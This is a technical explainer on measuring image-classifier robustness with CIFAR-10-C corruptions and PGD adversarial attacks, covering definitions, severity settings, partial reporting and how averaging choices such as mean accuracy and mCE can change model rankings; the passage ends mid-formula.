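# Evaluating image classifiers on CIFAR-10-C corruptions and PGD attacks: what averaged robustness scores do and do not show

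## Two ways to measure robustness: average damage and worst-case damage

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is the degree to which those labels stay correct when the picture changes in ways that should not affect the label, such as sensor noise, lens blur, or a faint pattern added on purpose. Researchers mostly measure robustness in one of two ways. They apply a fixed set of corruptions to the test images and report the average accuracy, or they run an algorithm that searches for the most harmful small change to each image and count the images still labeled correctly. For small images, the usual benchmark for the first method is CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted test images. The usual algorithm for the second is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in repeated small steps.

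Both tests start from CIFAR-10, a dataset that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap, so every image has one right answer. Pickup trucks, for example, are in neither the automobile nor the truck class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

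### Accuracy, loss and training

In this section, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the classifier. A neural network computes ten scores for *x*, one per class, and turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Its answer *f*(*x*) is the class with the highest probability. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which *f*(*x*) = *y*. An early network on Krizhevsky's page had an 18% error rate, or 82% clean accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a much larger network in the ordinary way, and it reached 95.2%.

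Accuracy is hard to optimise directly because each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so a slight improvement in the network usually doesn't change it. Training instead minimises a loss, a number that varies smoothly with the network's output. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss is written *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), where θ stands for the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers.

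The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Training uses the slopes with respect to the parameters θ to adjust them and lower the loss. An attack keeps θ fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the image, one for each of the 3,072 pixel values, to raise the loss. Suppose each of these slopes has size 0.0002, so that changing a single pixel value by 1 changes the loss by only 0.0002. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values by 8, each in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about 3,072 × 8 × 0.0002 ≈ 4.9, as long as the slopes stay roughly constant. That is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 90% to below 1%.

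Standard training minimises the average loss on unattacked training images, with ordinary cropping and flipping as the only alterations. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop: the algorithm first perturbs the training images so as to raise the loss, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

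Here *D* is the distribution of images and their labels, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 numbers to add to the image, and *S* is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the training. In 2017, their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, about eight points below the standard network's, and correctly labelled 45.8% of the test images after a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8. By March 2021, the best entry on the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced had reached 66.56% at the same limit, against stronger attacks.

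### The size of a perturbation

Whether a perturbation is "at most 8" depends on the norm used to measure its size. If an image has only three pixel values, 120, 64 and 200, and they are changed to 123, 60 and 200, the perturbation is δ = (3, −4, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value, here 4. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The perturbation (4, 4, 4) has the same ℓ∞ norm but a larger ℓ2 norm, about 6.9, while (0, 5, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm as the first but a larger ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every value can therefore change by up to the full limit, whereas under an ℓ2 limit, changing one value reduces how much the others can change.

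The letter ε denotes the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Its value depends on the pixel scale. Many authors divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) on that scale is the same limit as ε = 8 on the original scale.

### The two definitions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the work that introduced CIFAR-10-C, define corruption robustness as

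$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

(Their printed version has one bracket out of place; *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) prints the formula correctly.) A corruption *c* is a function that turns a clean image into a damaged one, for instance by adding fog. The inner term, with ℙ for probability, is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after that damage. The outer term averages this share over the collection *C*, ideally with weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. On the benchmark, both terms are unweighted means, the inner over 10,000 images and the outer over 15 or 19 corruption types at five severity levels. Fog therefore counts as much as Gaussian noise, even for a camera that is never used in fog.

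Robust accuracy replaces the average over damage with a minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the predicted label is correct and zero when it is wrong. The expression under "min" limits δ to size ε, measured in the norm given by *p* (∞ or 2). For one image, the minimum is one if every allowed perturbation leaves the label correct, and zero otherwise. Averaging over images gives the share that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, which is how Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run an attack such as PGD and count the images that are still classified correctly. Since the attack can miss a harmful perturbation, the number they report is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

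*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates both measures to the classifier's error set, the region of the 3,072-dimensional image space where its label is wrong. Corruption robustness is the share of corrupted images that land outside this region. Adversarial robustness is the share of clean images whose nearest point in the region is more than ε away. Corruption robustness therefore depends on the error set's volume, while adversarial robustness depends on its distance from clean images. In a space with this many dimensions, an error set can take up little volume and still lie close to most images.

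Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong is a flat plane, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel value. A typical noisy image then lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of such noisy images, the plane must be 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1% of a normal distribution. So a classifier that is 99% accurate under the noise still has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. Real networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured several CIFAR-10 networks, the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction for most test images. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors farther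 away than predicted.

### One perturbation for all images, or one for each

Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast their own measure with a "popular notion of adversarial robustness", which they write as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

with *b* a small budget in the role of ε. The minimum now stands outside the probability. Read literally, the attacker picks a single δ, adds it to every test image alike, and wants the δ that does most harm overall. A PGD evaluation searches for a separate δ for each image. For corruption robustness the order of the operations is harmless, because an average over corruptions and an average over images give the same result whichever comes first. A minimum and an average cannot change places in this way.

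Three images are enough to show it. Suppose the attacker has four options: leave the image alone, or add one of three perturbations.

| Image | No change | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | wrong | right | right |
| Ship | right | right | wrong | right |
| Frog | right | right | right | wrong |

Clean accuracy is 100%. With the same classifier and options, accuracy then depends on how the option is chosen. Choosing at random gives an average accuracy of 75%, because 9 of the 12 entries are right. If an attacker must use one option for all three images, accuracy is 67%, because each of the three perturbations breaks exactly one image. If the attacker can choose a different option for each image, the classifier gets all three wrong and robust accuracy is 0%.

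Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, distinguish the two adversarial quantities and prove an ordering. In terms of accuracy, per-image accuracy is never above shared-perturbation accuracy, which is never above clean accuracy, as in the example. This holds because an attacker who can choose a different δ for each image can always use the same one everywhere, and an attacker restricted to one shared δ can always choose zero.

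The gap can be wide on real networks. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) includes a CIFAR-10 network with standard training whose accuracy drops from 96.2% on clean images to 20.2% under one shared perturbation. After adversarial training with PGD, the same architecture drops only from 86.8% to 86.1%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, also trained against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255, lost more than 40 points when the attack could choose a separate perturbation for each image. The comparison is rough because the two networks are separate, but differences between them could not plausibly explain a gap of that size.

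The choice can also reverse a ranking. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), a CIFAR-10 network trained against shared perturbations was the most robust of the tested models under a shared perturbation, but less robust than the PGD-trained network under per-image PGD. Mummadi and colleagues found the same reversal on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and the attacker tries to make it output a chosen false scene. A network with ordinary adversarial training resisted per-image perturbations up to an ℓ∞ size of about 11, compared with 5.9 for a network trained on shared perturbations with their own method. With one perturbation for all scenes, the figures were 62.5 and 111.7.

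Hendrycks and Dietterich probably did not mean to propose the shared version. They cite Mądry and colleagues, whose formula has the maximum inside the expectation, and the misplaced minimum looks like shorthand. But anyone who implemented the printed formula would be running a much easier test than the one used to measure published robust accuracies.

### What each score has already averaged

Even when the minimum is taken in the right place, "worst case" applies only within each image. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the usual adversarial risk from a true worst-case risk, which is the highest loss on any input that could occur. The adversarial risk takes the worst loss near each image and then averages over images. A robust accuracy of 50% is therefore still a mean, and it doesn't show which half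 of the images failed.

Worst-case accuracy also ignores how many of the allowed perturbations break an image. An image scores zero whether one perturbation causes an error or half of them do. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure between the two extremes, in which an image counts as a failure only if more than a share ρ of random perturbations lead to a wrong label. In the table above, each image fails under one option in four, so lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 changes the score from 100% to 0%.

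The distinction matters for comparing training methods. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets, both under attack and under random perturbations. Adversarial training generally improved both results but reduced clean accuracy to some extent. Methods designed for random perturbations kept clean accuracy high and did well on random perturbations, but were less accurate under attack.

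The loss of detail is easier to see in corruption scores, since anyone who computes the mean has the separate results in hand. Dropping them is normal practice. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) averages over all corruption types and severity levels for what it calls a "stable summary score". *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) keeps the five severity levels apart but averages over 19 corruption types. It describes this as standard and gives as one reason that averaging sets aside the idiosyncrasies of individual types. That is sensible for tracking how accuracy falls as damage grows, but someone choosing a classifier for a camera that will work in fog needs to know how each model performs in fog. Both scores are already averages when they are used to compare two models, so the question is what the averaging leaves out and when the omission is large enough to change which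 model looks better.

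## The CIFAR-10-C images and their severity levels

CIFAR-10-C contains multiple copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with a different type or severity of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the corruptions for ImageNet-C, which uses larger images in 1,000 classes, and released CIFAR-10-C as a small-image version of it. The test uses 15 corruption types in four groups. Each group also has one extra type that researchers can use while developing a method.

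| Group | Test types | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of the corruption types imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light. Impulse noise scatters coloured specks over the image and can come from bit errors. Motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves rapidly towards an object. Brightness is in the weather group because it represents changes in daylight. Elastic transformations stretch or contract small regions of the image, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens.

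Each corruption type comes at five severity levels, so the 15 test types give 75 combinations of type and level, or cells, with 10,000 images each. The four extra types bring the total to 95 cells and 950,000 images; rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* gives the same image count.

Every cell holds the same photographs, so if a classifier scores 85% under fog and 60% under noise, the difference comes from the corruptions. For the same reason, the 750,000 test images carry less information than 750,000 separate photographs would. An accuracy near 80% in one cell has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. Averaging over 75 cells shrinks that error much less than it would if each cell held different photographs, because an image that is hard to classify under one corruption tends to be hard under others.

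### The files and the rule against training on them

*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the page that distributes the data, describes the layout. Each image file is a NumPy array in .npy format. Its first 10,000 images have severity 1 and its last 10,000 have severity 5, with the other levels in between. An evaluator who wants only level 3 of a corruption type therefore takes images 20,001 to 30,000 from that type's file. All the image files share one label file, labels.npy.

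The download includes the four extra types, since its size of 2.9 GB matches 950,000 images of 3,072 bytes each. Torch-Uncertainty, a Python library with a loader for the data set, lists speckle_noise.npy alongside fog.npy and jpeg_compression.npy. The file name doesn't mark speckle noise as a validation type, and a program that reads every image file in the folder will average over 19 types instead of 15.

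Several corruptions are partly random. In ImageNet-C, for instance, each image has a unique fog cloud. The README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* states a strong preference for using the released ImageNet-C images over newly computed ones, so that every evaluation is deterministic and consistent. The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10-C.

The benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier copes with damage it has not met before. Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers train on additional data sets, crop and mirror the training images, and even use other distortions such as uniform noise. They discourage training on the test corruptions, because a network fitted to those types would look more robust than it is, and they ask anyone who does it to say so clearly. The extra types give researchers something else on which to compare settings. (How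 far permitted training distortions can resemble the test corruptions is a separate problem, which affects what the scores predict.)

A mean over all 19 types, such as the one in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, therefore includes the four types meant for validation. This is a problem only if the researchers tuned on those four, because part of the score then comes from corruptions that guided their choice of settings. A model with 75% accuracy on the 15 test types and 85% on the four extra ones would have a 19-type mean of 77.1%, about two points above its accuracy on the test types.

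### How the code sets severity

Each corruption type has its own list of five severity settings, written into the code as fixed numbers, so severity has no common unit across types. YAMLE, a Python package that includes an adapted copy of the original corruption code, has these settings for images of 32 pixels or less. The last column is calculated from the defocus settings.

| Level | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Contrast: share kept | Defocus blur: radius, smoothing | Defocus blur: weight of the original pixel |
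|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.3, 0.4 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.4, 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.5, 0.6 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.0, 0.2 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5, 0.1 | 11% |

For Gaussian noise, the code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and adds a random number to each. Level 5 uses the same noise as Ford and colleagues' linear example. A typical noisy image is at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.2 from the original at level 1, compared with 5.5 at level 5. The size of the noise doubles from level 1 to level 3 but grows by only a quarter from level 3 to level 5.

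The contrast corruption moves each pixel value towards the mean of its colour channel in that image. If the mean is 120, a value of 200 becomes 180 at level 1, 152 at level 3 and 132 at level 5. Going from level 4 to level 5 halves the remaining contrast.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights come from a disc that the code smooths slightly. At levels 1 to 3 the disc's radius is below one pixel, so the disc covers only the pixel itself and all the blur comes from the smoothing. The disc covers five pixels with nearly equal weights at level 4, and nine pixels at level 5. Neither the radius nor the smoothing setting is a good measure of the damage by itself, and the smoothing setting drops sharply just where the blur becomes much stronger.

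Some corruptions have parameters that do not move in a single direction across the five severity levels. The saturation corruption multiplies colour saturation by 0.3, 0.1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, with a small extra increase at the last two levels. The first two levels drain most of the colour from the image and the other three make it more vivid, so level 3 may well be a milder change than level 2. The elastic transformation, one of the 15 test types, combines a skew of the whole image with local warping. The skew gets weaker from level 1 to level 5, while the warping starts at level 2.

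The severity levels also correspond to different settings in different editions of the benchmark, so a severity 5 result on CIFAR-10-C is not directly comparable with one on ImageNet-C. For images larger than 64 pixels, YAMLE has noise settings from 0.08 to 0.38, so the strongest noise for small images falls between levels 1 and 2 for large ones. JPEG quality runs from 80 down to 40 for small images and from 25 down to 7 for large ones, so the mildest compression for large images is heavier than the strongest for small ones.

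YAMLE's documentation mentions changes to the original code for image size and motion blur, and the removal of an unrelated attack. The settings in the table are therefore probably the original ones, but motion-blurred images made with this package would not match the released files.

### Level 3 is much harder for some types than for others

Khan, Syed and Bukhari (2026), in *Technical Note on*, report separate accuracies for seven corruption types at levels 2 and 3. One of their models is CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs and which they did not adapt to CIFAR-10. The last row is the plain average of the rows above it.

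| Corruption type | Accuracy at level 2 | Accuracy at level 3 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59.5% | 45.8% | 13.7 |
| Motion blur | 79.0% | 71.3% | 7.7 |
| Frost | 82.4% | 76.3% | 6.1 |
| Defocus blur | 86.3% | 83.5% | 2.8 |
| Contrast | 86.9% | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| Fog | 86.1% | 84.9% | 1.2 |
| Brightness | 87.5% | 87.3% | 0.2 |
| Mean | 81.1% | 76.3% | 4.8 |

At level 3, accuracy under brightness is more than 40 points higher than under Gaussian noise. The network is less accurate on noise at level 2 than on any other type in the table at level 3. Going from level 2 to level 3 lowers accuracy by almost nothing to nearly 14 points, depending on the type, although the noise setting rises only from 0.06 to 0.08. To account for differences in difficulty between types, Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's errors on each type by those of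 a baseline model.

Differences of a few tenths of a point in this table mean little, because CLIP's overall mean varied by about one point between three random seeds. The network did not change between seeds, which suggests that each run used a sample of the images. The large differences in the table far exceed this variation.

The difficulty of a level also depends on the network. In Khan and colleagues' per-type results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, accuracy falls by 10.4 points from level 2 to level 3 of contrast, compared with 1.9 for CLIP. For defocus blur, it falls by 9.7 points, compared with 2.8 for CLIP. The ResNet-50 figures match an earlier version of the network than the one in the main results, but each comparison between levels uses the same version. So no single choice of new settings can make level 3 equally hard across corruption types for both networks.

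### Reporting severe levels, mild levels or all five

At mild levels most classifiers stay close to their clean accuracy, so a mean over levels 1 and 2 mostly repeats the ranking on undamaged images. At level 5 a weak classifier can approach 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, and differences between weak classifiers shrink again. The choice of levels can also reverse a ranking. In an invented example, network A has accuracies of 93, 88, 78, 60 and 41% at the five levels, and network B has 89, 86, 80, 69 and 56%. A leads by 3 points on the mean of levels 1 and 2, but B leads by 15 on level 5 and by 4 on the mean of all five. Each comparison is correct, but a reader given only one cannot work out the others.

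CLIP's measured accuracy averages 78.7% over seven corruption types at levels 2 and 3. If accuracy never rises from one level to the next and never drops below 10%, it is between 81.1% and 100% at level 1 and between 10% and 76.3% at levels 4 and 5. The mean over all five levels could then be anywhere from 52% to 82%. It is unlikely to be near 52%, because accuracy would have to collapse under fog and brightness too, but the two-level mean doesn't rule that out.

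The choice of severity level can also change how useful a method appears. Khan and colleagues developed a way to correct a network's internal features without further training. On ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy by 0.59 points at level 1, 4.30 points at level 3 and 1.21 points at level 5. They argue that mild noise leaves little to correct, while extreme noise destroys information that no correction can restore. If that is right, reporting only level 5 would miss most of the benefit, while level 3 alone would show the method at its best. The size of the gain at level 3 is uncertain, however, because their separate per-type results, from the earlier version of the network, show a gain of only 0.8 points at that level.

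Testing at all five severity levels gives the most complete results, but their mean mixes results on nearly clean images with results on badly damaged ones. A curve with one point per level shows the differences between levels and requires only five numbers.

### Can people still recognise the images at level 5?

A wrong answer at level 5 counts against a classifier only if the object in the image is still recognizable. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that ImageNet-C corruptions "can range from negligible to pulverizing", and they consider human vision robust to many of them. But ImageNet-C images are larger than CIFAR-10-C images. With YAMLE's settings, level 5 pixelation reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to 56 by 56, which is still more than the 32 by 32 pixels of an uncorrupted CIFAR-10 image. It reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 20 by 20 pixels, or 39% of the original number.

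Some corruption types preserve more information than others. Level 5 contrast compresses a range of 255 pixel values to about 38, so an image looks almost uniformly grey, but stretching the values back out restores most of it. Level 5 Gaussian noise shifts a typical pixel value by about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. No simple operation reverses this, although a viewer can average over neighbouring pixels, and large shapes should survive better than small details. People would therefore probably do well on some level 5 images and less well on others, but these differences don't establish how accurate they would be.

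The human evidence that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite is from 2017. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found that people were more robust than convolutional networks to Gaussian noise and blur, even after the networks had trained on those distortions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks made different errors on noisy and elastically deformed images. Both studies predate CIFAR-10-C, so they did not measure how accurately people label its images. An evaluator who relies on level 5 would benefit from knowing human accuracy on the same files for each corruption type. If people reached 95% under a given type, a classifier at 60% would have much room to improve, but if they reached only 65%, most of the classifier's errors could be due to missing information.

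### Partial reporting in recent work

Recent papers report different parts of the data set. Khan and colleagues cite limited computing resources as the reason for using only 14 of the 75 test cells: one noise type, two blurs, three weather types and contrast, each at levels 2 and 3. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* average over every type. Any non-empty choice of types can be combined with any non-empty choice of levels, so even without the extra types there are about a million possible means that could be called accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

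CLIP's mean accuracy depends heavily on which corruptions and severity levels are averaged. It is 86.7% on brightness, contrast, fog and defocus blur at level 2, but 64.5% on Gaussian noise, motion blur and frost at level 3. If two papers had each published one of these figures, a comparison table would show a 22-point gap for the same model. Removing only Gaussian noise from the set that Khan and colleagues chose would raise CLIP's score from 78.7% to 83.0%, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method.

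Results on the same corruption types and severity levels are not always comparable. In the main results of Khan and colleagues, ResNet-50 without any correction has an accuracy of 68.5%. In a second comparison on the same seven types and two levels, its accuracy is 59.5% because they used the earlier version. Accuracy ranged from 59.5% to 78.3% across their training runs, and they warn readers not to assume that the two sets of results share a starting point.

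Corruption accuracy also differs between two experiments in Kim's (2026) *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, which tests whether a network with most of its connections removed can replace the full network. In one experiment on CIFAR-10-C, the full ResNet-18 has 94.62% clean accuracy and 65.71% corruption accuracy. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, a full ResNet-18 has similar clean accuracy, 94.53%, but 72.42% corruption accuracy. Kim defines corruption accuracy by a protocol specific to each setting, so the gap could come from different test conditions or from differences between the trained networks.

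Removing 80% of the connections lowered corruption accuracy by 1.57 points in the first experiment and by 1.15 points in the second. Each comparison is valid because it uses the same test for the full and reduced networks. Comparing the full network from the first experiment with the reduced one from the second would make removing connections seem to improve corruption accuracy by more than 5 points.

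The ImageNet-C README, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, advises leaderboard readers to check each paper's results on all 15 corruption types, which is possible only if the papers report them. Khan and colleagues list results for all 14 of their combinations of corruption type and severity level, so anyone with results for the same combinations can compare on those alone, even if the two papers' averages include different ones.

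## What a mean over corruption types computes

Even when two papers average over the same 15 corruption types, their results depend on how they weight each type. A plain mean gives each type a weight of 1/15, and that choice can determine which of two classifiers scores higher.

### A tie that depends on the weights

In this invented example of two classifiers, A and B, a classifier has the same accuracy on every corruption type within a group. The last three columns average these accuracies in different ways.

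| | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | 15 types | Four groups weighted equally | 19 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| B | 82% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 74.1% |

CIFAR-10-C has three noise types and four types in each of the other three groups, so A's mean over the 15 types is (3 × 50 + 4 × 75 + 4 × 85 + 4 × 80) / 15 = 1,110 / 15 = 74.0%. B's accuracies also add up to 1,110, so the two tie, although B is 32 points higher on noise. Weighting the four groups equally raises the share of noise from 20% to 25% and puts B two points ahead. Using all 19 types raises the share of noise only to 21%, and B then leads by 0.4 points if accuracy on each extra type equals the accuracy for its group.

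Suppose noise has weight *w* and the other three groups share the rest equally. A trails by 32 points on noise and leads by an average of 8 on the other groups, so its overall lead is 8(1 − *w*) − 32*w* = 8 − 40*w*. This is zero when *w* is 20%, which is the share of noise types among the 15.

A and B would not tie for a buyer with a particular use in mind. For a camera that works mostly in the dark, the weights might be 60% noise, 20% blur, 10% weather and 10% digital, which gives A 61.5% and B 78.6%. For a roadside camera, weights of 50% weather, 20% blur, 20% digital and 10% noise give A 78.5% and B 73.0%.

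If one classifier is at least as accurate as another on every corruption type, its weighted mean is at least as high whatever the weights. Otherwise, the gap between the two weighted means can range from one classifier's largest lead on a single type to the other's. Here that range runs from a 32-point lead for B to a 14-point lead for A.

Weighting corruption types equally doesn't give them equal influence on a ranking. If ten classifiers differ by up to 30 points on Gaussian noise but only 2 on brightness, their order depends more on noise than on brightness.

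### Dividing by a baseline's errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a different summary, the mean corruption error (mCE). For a classifier *f* and a corruption type *c*, they first compute a corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{E_{1,c}^f+E_{2,c}^f+\dots+E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{base}}+E_{2,c}^{\text{base}}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{\text{base}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

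Here *E* is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong on type *c*, and its first subscript is the severity level, from 1 to 5. The baseline on ImageNet-C is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Papers usually report mCE as a percentage, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption type accounts for differences in difficulty. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a brightness change does. AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels, ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. An error of 50% would therefore be a small improvement on AlexNet under brightness but a very large one under impulse noise.

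The division is also a choice of weights, because each point of error on a type counts in inverse proportion to the baseline's error there. With AlexNet as the baseline, a point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", including one that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into the plain mean error. Any baseline does put the types on a common scale, but two baselines can rank the same classifiers differently. An invented case with only two corruption types is enough to show it:

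| | Error on hard type | Error on easy type | Plain mean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 10% | 45.0% | 100.0 |
| Model X | 40% | 9% | 24.5% | 70.0 |
| Model Y | 44% | 6% | 25.0% | 57.5 |

X has the lower plain mean error, but Y has the lower mCE because X's 4-point advantage on the hard type is only 5% of the baseline's error there, while Y's 3-point advantage on the easy type is 30%. On 500 images of each type, X would make 245 mistakes and Y 250. X is the better choice for someone who wants the fewest mistakes on that mixture, even though its mCE is much worse.

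### Measuring the decline

A classifier with few errors on clean images will usually have fewer errors on corrupted ones too, so a low mCE can simply reflect high clean accuracy. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{base}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{base}}\right)}$$

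The relative mCE is the mean of this quantity over the 15 types. (The printed formula lacks the inner brackets, but the published results fit the version with them. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the decline is about 47.0 points against AlexNet's 45.1, which gives the published value of 104.)

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error on ImageNet fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed, and that ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. Their per-type results imply that AlexNet's accuracy drops about 35 points, from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's drops about 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%.

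By the same figures, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, which most people would call an improvement. AlexNet also has fewer points to lose, because it starts at 56.5%. So "barely changed" is right for the number of points lost, but the proportion lost is also a reasonable measure of decline.

The pattern also did not hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-101, a larger network in the same 2019 comparison, had a relative mCE of 80.1. Without its own method added, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports an ordinary mCE of 56.2 for ConvNeXt-small, a newer convolutional network with a modern training recipe.

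Relative mCE is also sensitive to corruption types that hardly hurt the baseline. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17.2 percentage points, so a large drop in another network's accuracy on that type produces a very large ratio. SqueezeNet, a compact network with about AlexNet's clean accuracy, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG and a relative mCE of 117.9. Its mean over the other 14 types is about 110.

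For CIFAR-10-C, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) lists plain mean accuracy, mCE and relative mCE as possible summaries. Papers usually report the plain mean. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) averages accuracy over the 15 corruption types, and *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) averages it over the full data set. A plain mean needs no baseline and is the accuracy on an equal mixture of the listed corruptions. It cannot be compared with an mCE, even after subtracting it from 100 to get an error rate.

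### Similar corruptions count more than once

Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are three entries on the list, but a network that copes with one of them tends to cope with the others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to measure this. They train three copies of a network with the same settings. One copy sees only clean images, and the other two each see one of two corruption types on half the images in every training batch. All three then classify a clean test set and a test set with each corruption. For each copy and each corruption, Laugros and colleagues compute a robustness score *R*, the accuracy on corrupted images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score of types *c*₁ and *c*₂ is

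$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

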